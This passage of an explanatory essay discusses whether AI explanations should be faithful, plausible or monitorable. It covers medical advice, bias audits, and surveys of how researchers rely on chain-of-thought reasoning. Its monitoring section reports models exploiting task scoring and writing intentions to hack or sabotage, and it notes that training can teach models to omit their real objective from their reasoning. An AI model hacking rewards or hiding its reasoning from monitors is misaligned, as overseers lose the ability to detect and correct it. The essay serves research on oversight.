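The proof assumes that acceptance depends only on how plausible the explanation is. A real doctor also has information about the patient that the model lacks, and may correct some of the model's errors however plausible the explanation is. But the result still shows that making every explanation more convincing is the wrong goal.

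When a model advises someone, its explanation needs to include something that person can check. If it recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidney function has fallen, the doctor can look at the lab results, but a reason like "a holistic assessment of the patient" gives the doctor nothing specific to check.

The kidney result is a reason to lower the dose even if the model never used it, so faithfulness matters less here. But a model can mislead the doctor with true statements by listing only those that favor its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having the model present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

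People still need faithful explanations if they are deciding how far to trust the model in general or if they cannot verify the content.

### Monitoring a model for misbehavior

Developers also use chains of thought to catch misbehavior, such as an AI agent exploiting a flaw in how its task is scored. Usually another program, called a monitor, reads the chain and flags anything suspicious so that developers can block or review the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring doesn't require a complete account of the model's reasoning. Misbehaving models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and a monitor can flag such remarks even if the chain omits most of what influenced the model.

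This use requires monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the model's reasoning can detect specified behavior. It is mostly a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the chain can leave out almost anything except signs of that behavior. It is stricter in one respect, because the monitor has to understand the text. The program that adds 10 to every Catalan number before printing it keeps a complete record of its results, but the record would mislead a reader who didn't know that 10 had been added.

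Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to reveal misbehavior. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed number of layers as the model produces each word, and it can return to the lower layers only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

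Propensity is less dependable because training can change it, such as by penalizing long chains. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. So although a stated intention to sabotage a task is strong evidence of a problem, its absence is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

Korbak and colleagues regard existing faithfulness tests as a proxy for monitorability. Most tests use simple questions, and they don't separate what a model has to write down from what it tends to write down. A more direct approach is to put models in test environments and measure how often monitors catch them misbehaving.

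#### Training for monitorability

Researchers have since tried to train models to write chains that are easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had a language model rate each chain from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility. They combined the two ratings as a geometric mean:

monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

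A chain that gets 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility scores 2, below the ordinary average of 2.5, because a monitor needs both.

They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. This reduced its average score on a set of hard science questions from 3.794 to 3.480. Then they trained it again, this time with a reward for chains that carry information about the answer. The model writes several chains for each question, with an answer after each one. Leaving aside an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

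reward = log(probability of the answer after its own chain / average probability of that answer after all the chains)

If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 on average, the reward is log 3 ≈ 1.1. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, as it would be for the position model, the reward is 0. The second round of training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

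Anwar and colleagues report that monitorability and faithfulness improved together. Ratings of coverage and legibility alone couldn't show this, because a judge that reads only the text would probably give the position model's copper tree full marks for both. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe behavior, which is more relevant because researchers can compare those predictions with what the model did.

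### Requirements by use

| Use | What the reader wants to know | What the explanation needs | Would the position model's copper tree do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What caused the model's error | Faithfulness | No |
| Bias audit | Whether an improper factor affected the decision | Faithfulness, above all completeness | No |
| Legal reasons | Which factors decided this case | Faithfulness about the main factors, in plain language | No |
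| Teaching | Why the answer is right | Validity, true premises and clarity | Yes |
| Checking an answer | Whether the answer is right | Validity and premises the reader can check | Yes |
| Advice | Whether to follow the recommendation | Content the reader can verify, including points against | Partly, since it gives only one side |
| Safety monitoring | Whether the model is misbehaving | Monitorability | No |

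### Should plausibility be a goal?

Plausibility doesn't appear in the table as a requirement for any use. Researchers disagree about whether developers should try to make explanations plausible anyway.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* takes the strictest view and recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or train explanation methods. It compares these methods to microscopes and MRI scanners, which let people see things they otherwise couldn't. Such instruments should be judged by how accurately they show the object being observed. Rewarding a scanner for producing the image a doctor expected would ignore that standard, as would rewarding an explanation method for matching human explanations.

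The paper also argues that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. In its example, an image classifier recognizes a bee by the flower next to it. A heat map over the flower might puzzle people, but a caption naming the flower shows them what the model did, even though a flower is a bad reason to classify something as a bee.

Its other main argument is that a convincing explanation makes someone more likely to accept a particular answer, and if that answer turns out to be wrong, they may lose trust in the whole system. This can happen even if the explanations are faithful, as the paper assumes they are for most of its argument.

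The paper does accept plausibility as an intermediate step, for example by training a model to give more plausible explanations when its answer is right than when it is wrong. This would help people catch errors, but it could conflict with faithfulness. If a model classifies whales as fish because they have fins and live in the sea, a faithful explanation of its mistake will sound reasonable to many people.

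Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". People explain things for many purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was correct, even if it was. Training a model to persuade therefore serves a different goal from the user's. If the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes what could have been an innocent mistake more like a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg add that users who understand the model's steps can judge for themselves whether they are plausible.

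This argument is very strong when the user is asking about the model, but weaker when the question is about the world, like the student's question about the factorial. In that case the user wants a good argument for the answer.

Agarwal and colleagues choose the criterion according to the application. They think faithfulness matters most in healthcare, finance and law, and plausibility in storytelling, education and creative work. The advantage of this view is that it accounts for people who don't care how the model works, for whom a faithful explanation can be useless.

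Sorting uses by field is too coarse because people in the same field may need different explanations. For the same diagnosis in one hospital, a developer may need to know why a model missed a tumor, a doctor may need evidence about the patient, and a medical student may need to learn the textbook argument.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that help people act. They think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may be too technical to be useful. One of their proposals is to have a language model translate the results of more faithful methods into ordinary language, followed by a check that the translation hasn't added or dropped any causes.

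Their warning is in tension with their recommendation that people evaluate a model's explanations as arguments, whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. If people use explanations this way, they can sometimes act safely on an unfaithful one, as the doctor does after confirming that the patient's kidney function has fallen. The warning still applies to actions that depend on a claim about the model, such as retraining it to ignore a particular word.

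Some of the disagreement arises because people use "plausible" to mean clear or well argued as well as persuasive. Developers have good reason to make explanations clear and easy to check, which will often make them more convincing too. But if developers reward persuasiveness itself, they also reward models for hiding weak reasons. The case against rewarding persuasiveness seems sound for every use in the table.

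### The objection that people rationalize too

People often can't explain their own decisions accurately, so it may seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from a model. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper is the classic source for this objection. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. The shoppers behaved much like the position model when it prints the copper tree.

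We accept explanations from doctors, judges and colleagues, and much of society depends on them. One objection is that if a doctor's stated reasons are good enough for a patient, the same reasons from a model should be good enough too.

Barez and colleagues give three replies:

- People in critical professions face cross-examination against other evidence, such as official documents and licensing, while people often use chains of thought without any such check.
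- People don't normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say, but training can teach a model to leave its real objective out of its reasoning, sometimes by accident.
- The law and morality restrict how far we can inspect a person's thoughts, but researchers are free to inspect a model's computation.

The reply about cross-examination is a criticism of how people use models. Models are easier to cross-examine than people in one way, because a researcher can change a single detail and ask the question again, and the model won't remember the first attempt. The reply about training overstates the contrast between models and people, since lawyers and diplomats also learn to give acceptable reasons that aren't their own. The reply about inspection is the strongest in principle, but the tracing by Lindsey and colleagues worked well on only a minority of prompts.

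We also don't rely on people's own explanations alone when we need to know what caused their behavior. Investigators of a plane crash use the flight recorder as well as the pilot's account. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, because asking managers why they rejected someone wouldn't establish whether the name affected the decision. The objection is right that a patient can often use good reasons without knowing whether they are faithful, but that doesn't lower the standard for debugging or audits.

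### How researchers use chains of thought in practice

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers to find out how often researchers rely on chains of thought being faithful. They took the most recent papers, from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o then assigned each paper to one of five levels:

| Level | How the paper treats chains of thought |
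|---|---|
| 0 | It makes no claim that they explain the model. |
| 1 | It mentions interpretability only as framing. |
| 2 | It shows them to people as explanations, but nothing else depends on this. |
| 3 | Part of its method treats them as a valid account of the model's process. |
| 4 | It relies on them for safety, oversight or a decision to deploy a system. |

To separate the top two levels from the rest, GPT-4o had to identify which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. It put 15.2% of the papers at level 2, 18.6% at level 3 and 3.1% at level 4. The last two add up to the headline figure of 21.7%. The monthly share at the top two levels didn't decline, despite the growing evidence of unfaithfulness.

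The share was higher in two fields where errors can be dangerous, medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and autonomous robots (14 of 37, or 38%). In law and finance, it was 3 of 13 (23%). These figures are imprecise because there are so few papers, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for medicine.

The researchers gave GPT-4o up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper, taken from the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and passages around words related to interpretability. To check its work, they classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing its labels. Their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80% of the papers.

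The check also suggests that 21.7% is too high. GPT-4o put 10 of the 100 papers at the top two levels when the human annotator did not. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o would have put about 22 papers there, and the annotator would have disagreed on nearly half. The true figure could then be closer to 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o wrongly placed lower. Barez and colleagues don't report how many there were.

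They explain that most of the disagreements involved papers that used chains of thought inside a method, for example to provide a reward signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. GPT-4o's instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they listed "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" under level 3. A reward for correct steps depends on whether the steps are valid, so it can work even if the chain is unfaithful. The instructions also put monitoring at level 4, although monitoring needs only monitorability. Some of the papers in the 21.7% may therefore be using chains of thought for purposes that don't require faithfulness.

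Barez and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from 276 papers whose central goal was interpretability. Chain of thought was the interpretability method in 20 of these (7.2%) and a component of the proposed method in another 81 (29.3%).
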